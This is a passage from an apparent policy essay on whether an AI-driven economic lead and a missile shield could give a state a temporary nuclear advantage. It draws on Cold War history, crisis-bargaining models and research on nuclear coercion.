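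History offers some support. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's economic output could amount to a 30-year technological lead. A rival could try to copy the leader's inventions, but spies and engineers work at human speed. If the leader made decades of progress each year, a stolen interceptor design could be obsolete before the rival had built a factory to produce it.

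Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of two competing economies to explore when an AI lead would widen. The leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the simulations followed the gap for 20 years. The gap closed in about a fifth of the simulations. In just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of those extreme cases, and the hundredfold gap then took about ten years to appear. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two economies converged.

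The fractions are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his inputs. He chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values. He drew the strength of AI's effect on its own progress evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed from the start that a technological lead reinforces itself. His results are therefore better evidence of which mechanism would matter than of how likely a permanent lead is. They also concern income, which doesn't by itself let a state coerce a nuclear-armed rival, as North Korea shows.

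The Forethought essay describes diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, as the most convincing objection. Japan and later China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. When a company sells access to its AI, other countries can train their own AI on its outputs. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this, according to The Korea Times. Machines are also hard to protect, because a buyer can take one apart.

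Much of the new industry might be outside the leading country. According to the essay, American AI companies would probably compete to direct foreign workers and factories, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. The essay tentatively concludes that a country or trading bloc could outgrow everyone else only if it started with more than half of world output and made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. The United States has about a quarter of world output, though the essay says an AI lead could plausibly lift it above half.

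A government might make that effort for the technology behind a missile shield even if it allowed other exports, so the diffusion objection is weaker for weapons than for the economy as a whole. But it isn't clear that the United States would benefit most. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race that follows. In that case, the state with the best AI might not be the one able to build 100,000 interceptors.

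### Could the rival cancel the shield before it works?

The first argument against any window is that building a shield is a bigger task than countering one. A shield gives no advantage until it can cope with the weapons a rival already has, whereas the rival only has to restore part of its ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls the Trump administration's three-year estimate for Golden Dome generous, but says even that would give a rival more than enough time to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

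Delaney notes that a very fast takeoff could catch China unprepared, while a very slow one might never give the United States a large lead. A takeoff between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time to notice and respond. But he adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China could see the progress and still misjudge what it meant.

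To gain a window against China, the leading state would therefore have to extend its present lead well beyond seven months, or build the shield in little more time than China would need to defeat it. Nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests that anyone is close to doing either, though that evidence could quickly become outdated if AI began to automate its own research.

Russia is less able than China to keep up in a long contest, but it already has far more warheads on its missiles, so the shield would have to be much larger to give any edge against it. North Korea has a small arsenal and little AI, so an edge against it could come sooner and last longer, unless China or Russia supplied it with decoys or missiles.

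## How were earlier periods of nuclear advantage judged?

A state can have a temporary advantage and not use it, or not realise it has one. Both happened to the United States during the Cold War. For four years it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Several times after that, officials or theorists thought one side could disarm the other or would soon be able to. They were often wrong about the size of the advantage, and at least once about which side had it.

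### The American monopoly

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had the bomb, but it had very few. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists nine weapons for 1946 and 13 for 1947. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), planners thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, and the armed forces lacked the teams to assemble even the few they had. A witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned this in 1947.

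American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of war plans that relied on a fast atomic air attack against Soviet industry. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that such an attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it. So even when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, American planners did not expect bombing alone to win the war.

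Some officers still wanted to strike before the Soviet Union built its own bomb. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that destroying a hostile force before it could attack was a form of defence. In 1947 the board that evaluated the nuclear tests at Bikini advised that the United States must be ready to use "offensive measures" before an enemy could significantly damage the country. The Joint Chiefs marked this advice for Truman's attention and told him the decision was political. Outside the government, Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell expressed similar ideas.

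The argument became public in August 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Anderson then recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks Truman, in his memoirs, read later ideas about deterrence back into these years. Officers at the time were planning to win a war, and several thought the best way was to attack first.

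### A larger advantage after the monopoly ended

The American advantage grew for some years after the Soviet test. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy, and the Soviet figures are rounded estimates by outside researchers.

| Year | American weapons | Their total yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 5 |
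| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 50 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 150 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 2,500 |

In June 1950 the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or hiding bombs in merchant ships. By 1954 the United States had ten times as many nuclear weapons as when its monopoly ended, with about 80 times the explosive power. But the Soviet arsenal was growing too, and a few dozen bombs could destroy the largest American cities once Soviet aircraft were able to deliver them.

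The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American lead a "wasting asset" in the title of an article, because officials knew they would lose it. In April 1950 they discussed what to do about it in NSC-68, formally the National Security Council's *A Report to the President Pursuant to the President's Directive* (1950). NSC-68 rejected an unprovoked attack, partly because officials expected Soviet forces to fight on and take most of Europe and Asia. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, points out that it also went well beyond defence, seeking military power so overwhelming that the Soviet Union would retreat without a shot being fired.

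The United States never carried out this plan. According to Trachtenberg, the rearmament that began in late 1950 took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. President Eisenhower cut military spending, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed an aggressive policy. Paul Nitze, who had drafted most of NSC-68, complained that the country was turning into "a sort of hedge-hog", unpleasant to attack but not very worrying at a distance.

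In 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memo to Dulles whether duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start a war at the best moment. The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower rejected the idea. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from central Germany to the Pacific in ruins and without a government. By the end of 1954, official policy ruled out preventive war.

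Trachtenberg's work has changed how historians see these years. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, he argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had thought. Still, the advocates of war never persuaded a president. The nuclear advantage protected American territory much better than it protected Europe, and nobody had a convincing plan for what would follow the bombing.

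### The missile gap and the 1961 study

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed as an ICBM. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

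The missile gap was in America's favour, and the American advantage grew during the years the country spent preparing for a Soviet one. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four. The United States had dozens of ICBMs, about 80 missiles on submarines and some 1,500 bombers.

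The discovery came during a crisis in which Khrushchev was threatening to end Western access to Berlin. The existing American war plan called for an attack that would have killed about half the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, studied a smaller option, in which a few dozen bombers would fly in low and destroy the Soviet bomber bases and missile sites before the Soviets could respond. He thought it had a fair chance of success, although the possible outcomes varied widely.

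If the attack missed some weapons, estimates of American deaths ranged from a few million to 10 or 15 million. Western Europe might lose tens of millions, because the Soviet Union also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles aimed there. Some of Kaysen's colleagues were appalled that anyone had done the study. Kennedy took it seriously enough to ask his generals detailed questions about a first strike, but he didn't order one.

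In October 1961 Kennedy had his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announce in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Khrushchev could tell from this that the Americans knew he had been bluffing. A year later he put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. Disclosing the American advantage may have helped Kennedy over Berlin, but it also gave Khrushchev a reason to look for a quick way to offset it.

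The 1961 study is probably the closest historical parallel to the first-strike plans that Pimpale and others discuss. The United States had about nine times as many weapons as the Soviet Union and knew where most Soviet long-range forces were. Even so, nobody could promise Kennedy that fewer than a million Americans would die.

### The window of vulnerability

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Soviet arsenal kept growing and overtook it in the late 1970s. American analysts worried most about the Soviet Union's large new ICBMs with MIRVs. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 older Titans in silos, and the Soviet Union would soon have enough warheads to aim at least two at each.

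Nitze set out the danger in a January 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*. The biography *America's Cold Warrior* describes his commitment to preserving American nuclear superiority, and he now feared that the Soviet Union was gaining superiority instead. In what became known as the Nitze scenario, a Soviet first strike would destroy the Minuteman force but leave most American cities standing. The president would still have submarine-launched missiles, but these were then too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. If he fired them at Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would destroy American cities in return, so he might give in.

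Later that year the CIA let a panel of outside experts known as Team B, which included Nitze, produce its own assessment of Soviet intentions. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had been too complacent. It sometimes treated a lack of evidence as a warning sign. For example, when it found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one in secret.

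Much of the argument depended on how accurately Soviet missiles could hit a silo. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within *r* metres of where it explodes, and half of all warheads land within *c* metres of their target. In the usual model, the chance that a silo survives one warhead is

0.5^((*r* ÷ *c*)²).

The table takes *r* as 350 metres and assumes that every warhead works and that errors are independent. The figures are illustrative.

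| Half of warheads land within | Chance that one destroys a silo | Chance that at least one of two does | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 metres | 74% | 93% | 66 |
| 500 metres | 29% | 49% | 507 |

An analyst who thought Soviet missiles were twice as accurate as they were would expect a Soviet strike to destroy nearly all American silos, when it would destroy only about half. American analysts seem to have made a similar mistake. In his article on the window of vulnerability, Podvig used Soviet documents to show that American estimates had substantially overstated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. He concluded that the window had never existed, and found no sign that Soviet leaders were trying to build a first-strike force.

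American officials didn't have those documents. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the window of vulnerability in 1980, and his administration then struggled to find a safe place to base the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads. In January 1983 he appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to settle the matter. The commission argued in its April report that looking at silos in isolation exaggerated the danger, because the Soviet Union would also have to destroy American bombers and could not easily surprise both.

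A Soviet first strike was difficult to time because missiles from submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases in about 15 minutes, while ICBMs took about 30 minutes to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases about 15 minutes before the ICBMs hit the silos, giving the president time to fire the Minuteman missiles. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed together, American radars and satellites would detect the ICBMs early enough for many bombers to take off. Neither kind of attack would destroy the American submarines at sea.

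The commission did not say that the silos were safe. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a small single-warhead ICBM that would be a less attractive target, and pursuing arms control. Congress allowed 50 MX missiles, and the government cancelled the small ICBM in 1992. It is fair to question whether putting a more valuable missile in the same silos made anyone safer. But the commission's point about judging all the forces together has held up better than Nitze's scenario, and the Soviet Union never tried to exploit the supposed window.

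### Tracking Soviet submarines

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Few outsiders knew about the navy's advantage, and many Americans worried about their silos at the time. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean, while American submarines could enter it directly from two long coasts.

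Early Soviet missiles also had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to come fairly close to the United States. *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013) quotes a Russian study on how long several classes of submarine took to reach their patrol areas. These journeys gave SOSUS, a network of American listening devices on the seabed, plenty of time to detect them. The US Navy also used ships towing strings of underwater microphones and intercepted Soviet radio signals.

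*Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, a blog post, describes how American submarines followed nearly every Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine that came within range of the United States. If war had broken out, they might have sunk the Yankees before any could fire. According to the post, this advantage depended on Soviet submarines staying relatively noisy, their crews remaining unaware of how often they were followed, and the submarines continuing to patrol the open sea.

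All three conditions eventually failed. The Soviet Union built quieter submarines. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold the Soviets secret naval communications from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, which helped them learn how exposed their submarines were. From the 1970s, they also deployed missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home, so newer submarines could stay in defended areas called bastions. Some went under the Arctic ice, where the noise of moving ice makes submarines harder to hear and can confuse homing torpedoes.

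*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a 2015 article by the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, uses this history to challenge the belief that a second-strike force is easy to build. They argue that American intelligence tracked submarines, and later mobile missiles, much better than most experts believed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, calls their evidence impressive but expects critics to object to how often the article relies on words like "likely" and "could have". Long and Green also caution readers not to take their argument further than they do.

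That caution matters because following most of the Soviet submarines would not have been enough, and the Soviet Union also had more than a thousand ICBMs. The United States probably had a much better chance of limiting the damage from a war than the public realised, but it probably could not have avoided retaliation. This advantage lasted longer than the missile gap scare or the window of vulnerability, perhaps because secrecy kept the Soviet Union from responding sooner.

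### The 2006 claim of nuclear primacy

In two 2006 articles, Lieber and Press made the bolder claim that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy all of a rival's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. Russia had 58% fewer ICBMs and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had, and its submarines made about two patrols a year, down from about 60. China had only 18 ICBMs. The United States had also made its missiles more accurate, including those on submarines, so the weakness Nitze had seen in them was gone.

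They tested the claim with a computer model in which a surprise American attack could destroy every Russian long-range weapon. They assumed that Russian forces were on normal peacetime footing and had no effective warning. They also expected a modest missile defence to help against the few missiles left after a first strike, much as the writers on AI do now.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, and Chen Yali argued that the model left out Russia's ability to launch on warning and the uncertainty any real planner would face. Peter Flory, a senior Pentagon official, denied that the United States was seeking a first-strike capability. The former Russian prime minister Yegor Gaidar worried that publishing such claims would push Moscow into a dangerous response.

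Lieber and Press had a reasonable answer to some of this criticism. They were measuring what the American force could do, whatever its purpose, and Russia's forces were in poor condition. But their model assumed surprise, so a president couldn't use it to judge how likely surprise was.

The opportunity, if there was one, did not last. Russia replaced many of its old missiles with new mobile ones and built new missile submarines. China now has more than 25 times as many ICBM launchers as it had ICBMs then. A state that feared American primacy would have made similar changes, but both countries had other reasons to modernise, so the changes don't prove that this fear drove them.

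### Did the advantages matter?

US officials saw periods of Soviet advantage in the late 1950s and late 1970s that did not exist, and they underestimated their own lead while worrying about the missile gap. Most outside experts did not realize how well the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines. No state used any of these advantages to launch a first strike.

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow argued broadly that states seldom go to war merely because the military balance favours them. Leaders also need a political reason to want a war. The nuclear cases fit this view fairly well. Truman and Eisenhower faced a powerful rival whose arsenal was growing, which is when the temptation to attack should be strongest, but they didn't think a war that left the Soviet Union ruined and Europe conquered was worth fighting.

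By contrast, Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the later Cold War kept competing for nuclear advantage because they did not believe the stalemate was permanent. They thought better technology could improve their position and that this would bring political benefits. Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) similarly describes American nuclear policy as a continuous search for superiority.

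Lebow and Green can both be right, because a leader can think an advantage is valuable without wanting to start a war. Horowitz and colleagues say the threat of mutual destruction eventually led both superpowers to give pre-emption a smaller role in their war plans. Green's evidence suggests that this did not end the search for better ways to find and destroy the other side's weapons. A state might want that ability so it could limit the damage if war came anyway, or make a rival more cautious in a crisis.

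Five cases are too few to support a firm rule. If every window had a 45% chance of an attack, independently of the others, there would have been about a 5% chance of no attack in any of the five (0.55^5). So five windows without an attack are good evidence only against a chance higher than about 45%. If only three of the windows were real, that limit rises to about 63%. The true probability was surely much lower, but the evidence for that comes mainly from what leaders said and did.

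*Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia built about 97% of all the nuclear warheads ever made. Nearly everything known about nuclear advantage therefore comes from one rivalry, and in every case where the advantage was probably real, the United States held it. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes steep barriers to finding out how nuclear weapons influenced even American decisions. Many records remain secret, and officials had reasons to describe their choices as more principled or more confident than they were.

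The AI writers describe a state with both a modern arsenal and a working missile shield, a combination no previous leader has had. In 1948 the United States was safe from nuclear retaliation but had only 50 bombs, which its planners did not think could defeat the Soviet Union. In 1961 it had more than enough weapons but could not rule out millions of American deaths. Truman's and Kennedy's restraint is still some evidence of how a democratic leader would behave with both the arsenal and the shield.

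The absence of an attack also doesn't show that the advantages had no effect. The fear of falling behind helped Kennedy win support for a larger missile force and made the MX missile politically possible. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, moved its submarines closer to home and built mobile ICBMs, all at considerable cost, and at least partly because its leaders felt exposed. Green and Long found evidence that Soviet leaders in the 1970s and 1980s doubted whether enough of their weapons would survive an American attack. Those doubts may have made them more cautious in some crises and more ready to launch on warning in others, effects that a count of wars would miss.

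## What could a state do with a temporary edge?

A state that trusted its missile shield could benefit without starting a war, by standing firm in disputes where it would otherwise give way. How much it would gain depends on the value of nuclear superiority, which theorists have disagreed about for decades.

### The nuclear revolution and damage limitation

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear weapons had revolutionized how states compete, because a lead in weapons gives little advantage once each side can destroy the other's cities even after absorbing an attack. The outcome of a dispute then depends on what Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, applied similar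 reasoning to regional disputes. They thought American interests in these disputes were seldom vital, so it was hard to justify policies that made an attack on American cities more likely.

The theory implies that rational states would ignore the nuclear balance, which is hard to reconcile with the Cold War search for advantage that Green describes.

Supporters of damage limitation think the amount of damage matters. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argues that a state with nuclear superiority can expect to suffer less damage in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and is more likely to get its way, even if both sides could retaliate.

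A 2018 NDU Press review of Kroenig's later book finds this hard to believe, because superiority would matter in this way only if a leader thought a dispute was worth 50 million casualties but not 70 million. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the same book, Glaser objected that even the smaller arsenal could make the stronger state's society collapse. Both objections are strong when superiority means only having more warheads, but weaker when it means having a shield that could reduce the loss from twenty cities to two. Even then, a country that lost its two largest cities might struggle to function.

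### Powell's model of brinkmanship

*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) treats missile defence as a bargaining problem. A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy it too, but as the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out, it can credibly raise the risk of a war nobody intends. In a crisis, each side keeps raising that risk until one backs down or events get out of control.

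Powell compares this to an auction in which each side bids the amount of risk it will run. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run only the risk that the lower bidder offered, because the crisis ends when one side quits. A state that knew its rival would outbid it would never start a crisis, so crises happen only when it is unclear which side is more determined. Even then, states usually stop well short of their limits. In one of Powell's examples, a state that would accept a 10% risk in return for certain victory runs a risk of about 1.5%, because bidding more would improve its chances but would not guarantee that its rival gave way.

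Missile defence reduces the harm a state expects if a crisis gets out of control, so the state can push harder in a confrontation. Powell modelled a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state that was probably the more determined of the two. Moderately good defences hardly changed either side's behaviour, but they made a nuclear attack on the United States more likely because it was no longer clear which side would back down first. The risk of an attack fell below its original level only when the defence was almost flawless. Even the risk that a nuclear weapon would get through kept rising until the defence was very good.

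Glaser and Fetter warned that leaders might overestimate how well a shield works. In Powell's model, the danger grows even when leaders judge the shield correctly, because they choose to take more risk. The United States still gains overall in the model because it gets its way more often. Powell calls his numbers only suggestive, and he didn't model a rival as large as Russia or China.

### A worked example

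A simpler calculation shows why the quality of the shield matters so much. Let *G* be the value of winning a dispute, *L* the loss from full retaliation and *d* the share of that loss the shield prevents. Suppose that backing down costs nothing and that *r* is the risk that standing firm leads to nuclear retaliation. Standing firm is worthwhile if

(1 − *r*) × *G* > *r* × *L* × (1 − *d*),

which is the same as

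*r* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*(1 − *d*)).

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 20, a state without a shield would stand firm up to a risk of about 5%. That limit would rise to 33% if a shield prevented 90% of the loss, and to 83% if it prevented 99%.

If *L* is the loss of twenty cities, a shield with *d* = 0.9 leaves two destroyed and makes its owner willing to accept seven times as much risk. A follower of Jervis could use the same formula but dispute the value of *d*. If losing two cities were three-quarters as bad as losing twenty, a shield that stopped nine-tenths of the warheads would prevent only a quarter of the loss, and the highest risk its owner would accept would rise from 5% to only 6%.

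No leader would know *d* exactly. The table shows the highest acceptable risk when there is some chance that the shield fails completely.

| Chance of complete failure | Limit, if the shield otherwise prevents 90% of the loss | Limit, if it otherwise prevents 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 83% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% |
| 20% | 15% | 19% |
| 50% | 8% | 9% |

A small doubt about whether a shield will work matters more when the shield is better. With a 5% chance of complete failure, even an otherwise perfect shield would give a limit of only 50%. A leader who thought there was a 20% chance of complete failure would gain little from making the shield 99% effective instead of 90%, and would gain more from finding out whether it worked.

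The outcome also depends on what the rival believes about the shield. Suppose the rival would accept a risk of up to 20%. If it knew that the shield had raised the leading state's limit to 33%, it would give way at once. If it thought the shield was worthless, it would expect the leading state to back down at 5%, so it would resist, and the crisis could continue until the risk reached 20%. The leading state could try to prevent this by demonstrating its shield, but a convincing demonstration might also help the rival defeat the shield.

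### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

Political scientists have tested some of these ideas against past crises. They distinguish deterrence from compellence, which aims to make an adversary change its behaviour or give something up. A state that wanted to exploit a missile shield would mostly be attempting compellence.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with more than 30% for other states. The study also found no nuclear advantage after accounting statistically for other influences and for the possibility that nuclear states pick different disputes. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, reports the same result for states with nuclear superiority over their target. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain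 that nuclear weapons are little use for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, and that a state using them as punishment would usually lose more than it gained.

Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion with a different database. He studied 52 cases in which one nuclear-armed state faced another in a crisis, and found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win. The result held after he controlled for conventional forces and for how states came to be in a crisis. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that the superior states were over ten times as likely as their opponents to achieve their basic goals.

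Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the entries in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. For example, the database records a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. A Stimson Center commentary also omits the Congo from its short list of cases that matter.

Sechser and Fuhrmann add that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compare to a coin flip. The comparison is unfair to Kroenig because, according to their own table, eight of the other ten crises had no winner and the inferior side won only two. They argue more convincingly that some of the victories were successes for deterrence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for instance, the United States was trying to protect Taiwan, not to make China give something up.

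Kroenig replies that hardly anything predicts success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and that military weakness even looks like an advantage in some of their models. He thinks the database is biased. Stronger states may also demand more, so two states could succeed equally often even though the stronger asked for a whole province and the weaker for a few villages.

In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins et al. reanalysed Kroenig's data and called his finding "extremely unrobust", because it changed when they coded and modelled the crises in other reasonable ways. They think an assured second strike matters more than superiority. If so, a shield that removed a rival's second strike could help a state much more than a larger arsenal would.

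*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) criticises both camps for neglecting how states select their disputes. States that expect to lose can avoid a crisis, so those that enter one tend to be well matched, and nobody can predict the winner from their arsenals. The paper analyses surprise threats separately because the target has no chance to avoid them. A state that revealed a working shield and made a demand on the same day would be making a surprise threat.

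There are few close precedents. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Dan Reiter notes that there have been only 19 overt nuclear threats, and that Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that brinkmanship seemed to matter in two important cases. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that studies disagree partly because different crises follow different logics, so the results depend on which cases a researcher includes.

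American threats against states without nuclear weapons may be the best guide to what a perfect shield would do, because the United States faced no nuclear retaliation. Sechser and Fuhrmann list failed threats against Panama, Iraq, Afghanistan and Serbia, and only two successes in the same period, against Haiti in 1994 and, temporarily, against Iraq in 1997. The United States used force after the failures. Safety from nuclear retaliation made fighting easier but did not make the other side give in. A shield might similarly let a state fight a conventional war against Russia or China, but either country would be much harder to defeat.

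### Would leaders rely on an untested system?

All of this assumes that leaders trust a shield that nobody can test at full scale. Nobody can test a first strike either. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether he would believe it and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it.

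With a prize of 1 and a loss of 20, a leader would need to be more than 95% sure of avoiding retaliation before striking. Suppose the AI puts the chance at 99%. The leader thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI's assessment is sound, and treats success as a coin flip if it isn't. The overall chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 94%,

which is just too low. The AI could earn more trust by making accurate predictions in other wars and exercises, but none of them would closely resemble a surprise attack on a nuclear power. Winter-Levy also thinks leaders would be cautious because they know what nuclear war looks like, whereas the cost of losing an AI race is much less certain. A leader who saw defeat in that race as equally disastrous might accept worse odds.

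Leaders might also refuse to strike because of the nuclear taboo, the widely held belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable even when it would bring a military advantage. American restraint between 1945 and 1949 is consistent with such a belief, though officials also had military reasons to hold back. *Standoffs* cites research on officials' strong reluctance even to suggest using nuclear weapons, and gives the example of the 1999 conflict over Kosovo, in which no senior American official is known to have proposed it. The taboo wouldn't stop a state from using non-nuclear interceptors, but it would discourage the nuclear first strike that most plans for a shield depend on.

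Pimpale thinks better technology could weaken the taboo. More accurate missiles could destroy their targets with much smaller warheads and little fallout. He estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people in the target country, rather than tens of millions, and points out that states already start wars with death tolls of that size. But his estimate leaves out deaths from retaliation if the strike failed, and the taboo has so far covered small nuclear weapons as well as large ones.

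Sechser and Fuhrmann also expect that any state that used nuclear weapons to win a concession would face sanctions and isolation, and that its neighbours would seek weapons of their own. Reiter questions whether leaders would worry much about this backlash when the stakes were highest. The stakes would probably be that high for a state with a chance to dominate every rival.

### Could a lasting AI lead coerce by other means?

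Technical dominance doesn't always bring political dominance. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology and still lost. Fearon noted that North Korea has also resisted a much richer rival. A missile shield over the United States wouldn't necessarily protect its allies, so a rival could respond to American pressure by threatening Warsaw or Tokyo.

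A state with a lasting lead in AI might be able to dominate its rivals without defeating their nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and suggest it could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or from much better drones. They also expect economic power to depend increasingly on access to advanced AI chips, so a leading state could pressure others by withholding chips. Pimpale argues that a state with a credible first-strike capability would have enormous leverage even if it never attacked.

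Winter-Levy agrees that new forms of coercion are possible, but says sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. That record comes from a world without superintelligence, so it can't rule out much stronger methods. But a cyberattack that destroyed a nuclear-armed state's electricity grid would threaten its survival, which is when its nuclear threats are most believable. Dominance below the nuclear level would therefore be most useful in disputes a rival cares less about, such as trade or influence in distant countries.

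### Defensive and aggressive uses

A shield's usefulness depends on what its owner wants from the rival. In the next table, a state without a shield would lose 20 from full retaliation. Only the leading state has a shield, which prevents 90% of its loss.

| Dispute | Value to leading state | Value to rival | Leading state's limit without shield | With shield | Rival's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
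| The rival threatens an ally the leading state values highly | 4 | 1 | 17% | 67% | 5% |
| Both sides care equally | 1 | 1 | 5% | 33% | 5% |
| The leading state demands that the rival disarm | 1 | 20 | 5% | 33% | 50% |

The leading state has the higher limit even without a shield when it is defending something it values highly. If it demands that the rival disarm, the rival has the higher limit, and the shield would reverse this only if it prevented more than 95% of the loss and there was no doubt that it worked. The shield makes the most difference when both sides care roughly equally about the outcome. Powell similarly concludes that a small nuclear state could usually deter an American attempt to overthrow its government unless the American defence was nearly flawless.

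A rival that gives up territory or changes a policy under pressure can try to reverse the concession once it has defeated the leading state's shield. If it expects to defeat the shield within seven months, it can also stall. An aggressive leading state would therefore want concessions that are hard to reverse, such as the destruction of the rival's warheads or the end of its AI programme. But the rival would accept the most risk to avoid these concessions.

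A defensive state could use the time to protect its own ability to retaliate. The Atlantic Council's *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome* argues for defending selected sites such as warning radars, command centres, submarine ports and some power facilities. It opposes space-based interceptors and argues that a nationwide shield would make nuclear war more likely. Site defences would give a president more time to decide in a crisis without doing much to stop a rival from retaliating against cities. They would also keep some of their value after the rival adapted, because it would still need more weapons to destroy each site.

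The leading state could also trade its edge for an arms control agreement. Pimpale doubts that it would have reason to sign a treaty that helped only the weaker side. That is plausible if the state expects to stay ahead, but if its edge will soon disappear, it may do better to bargain while the edge still gives it leverage, as the United States did with its missile defences before the 1972 treaty. The rival would still have to judge whether a nationwide shield was really defensive.

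## What would the threatened state do before the edge arrived?

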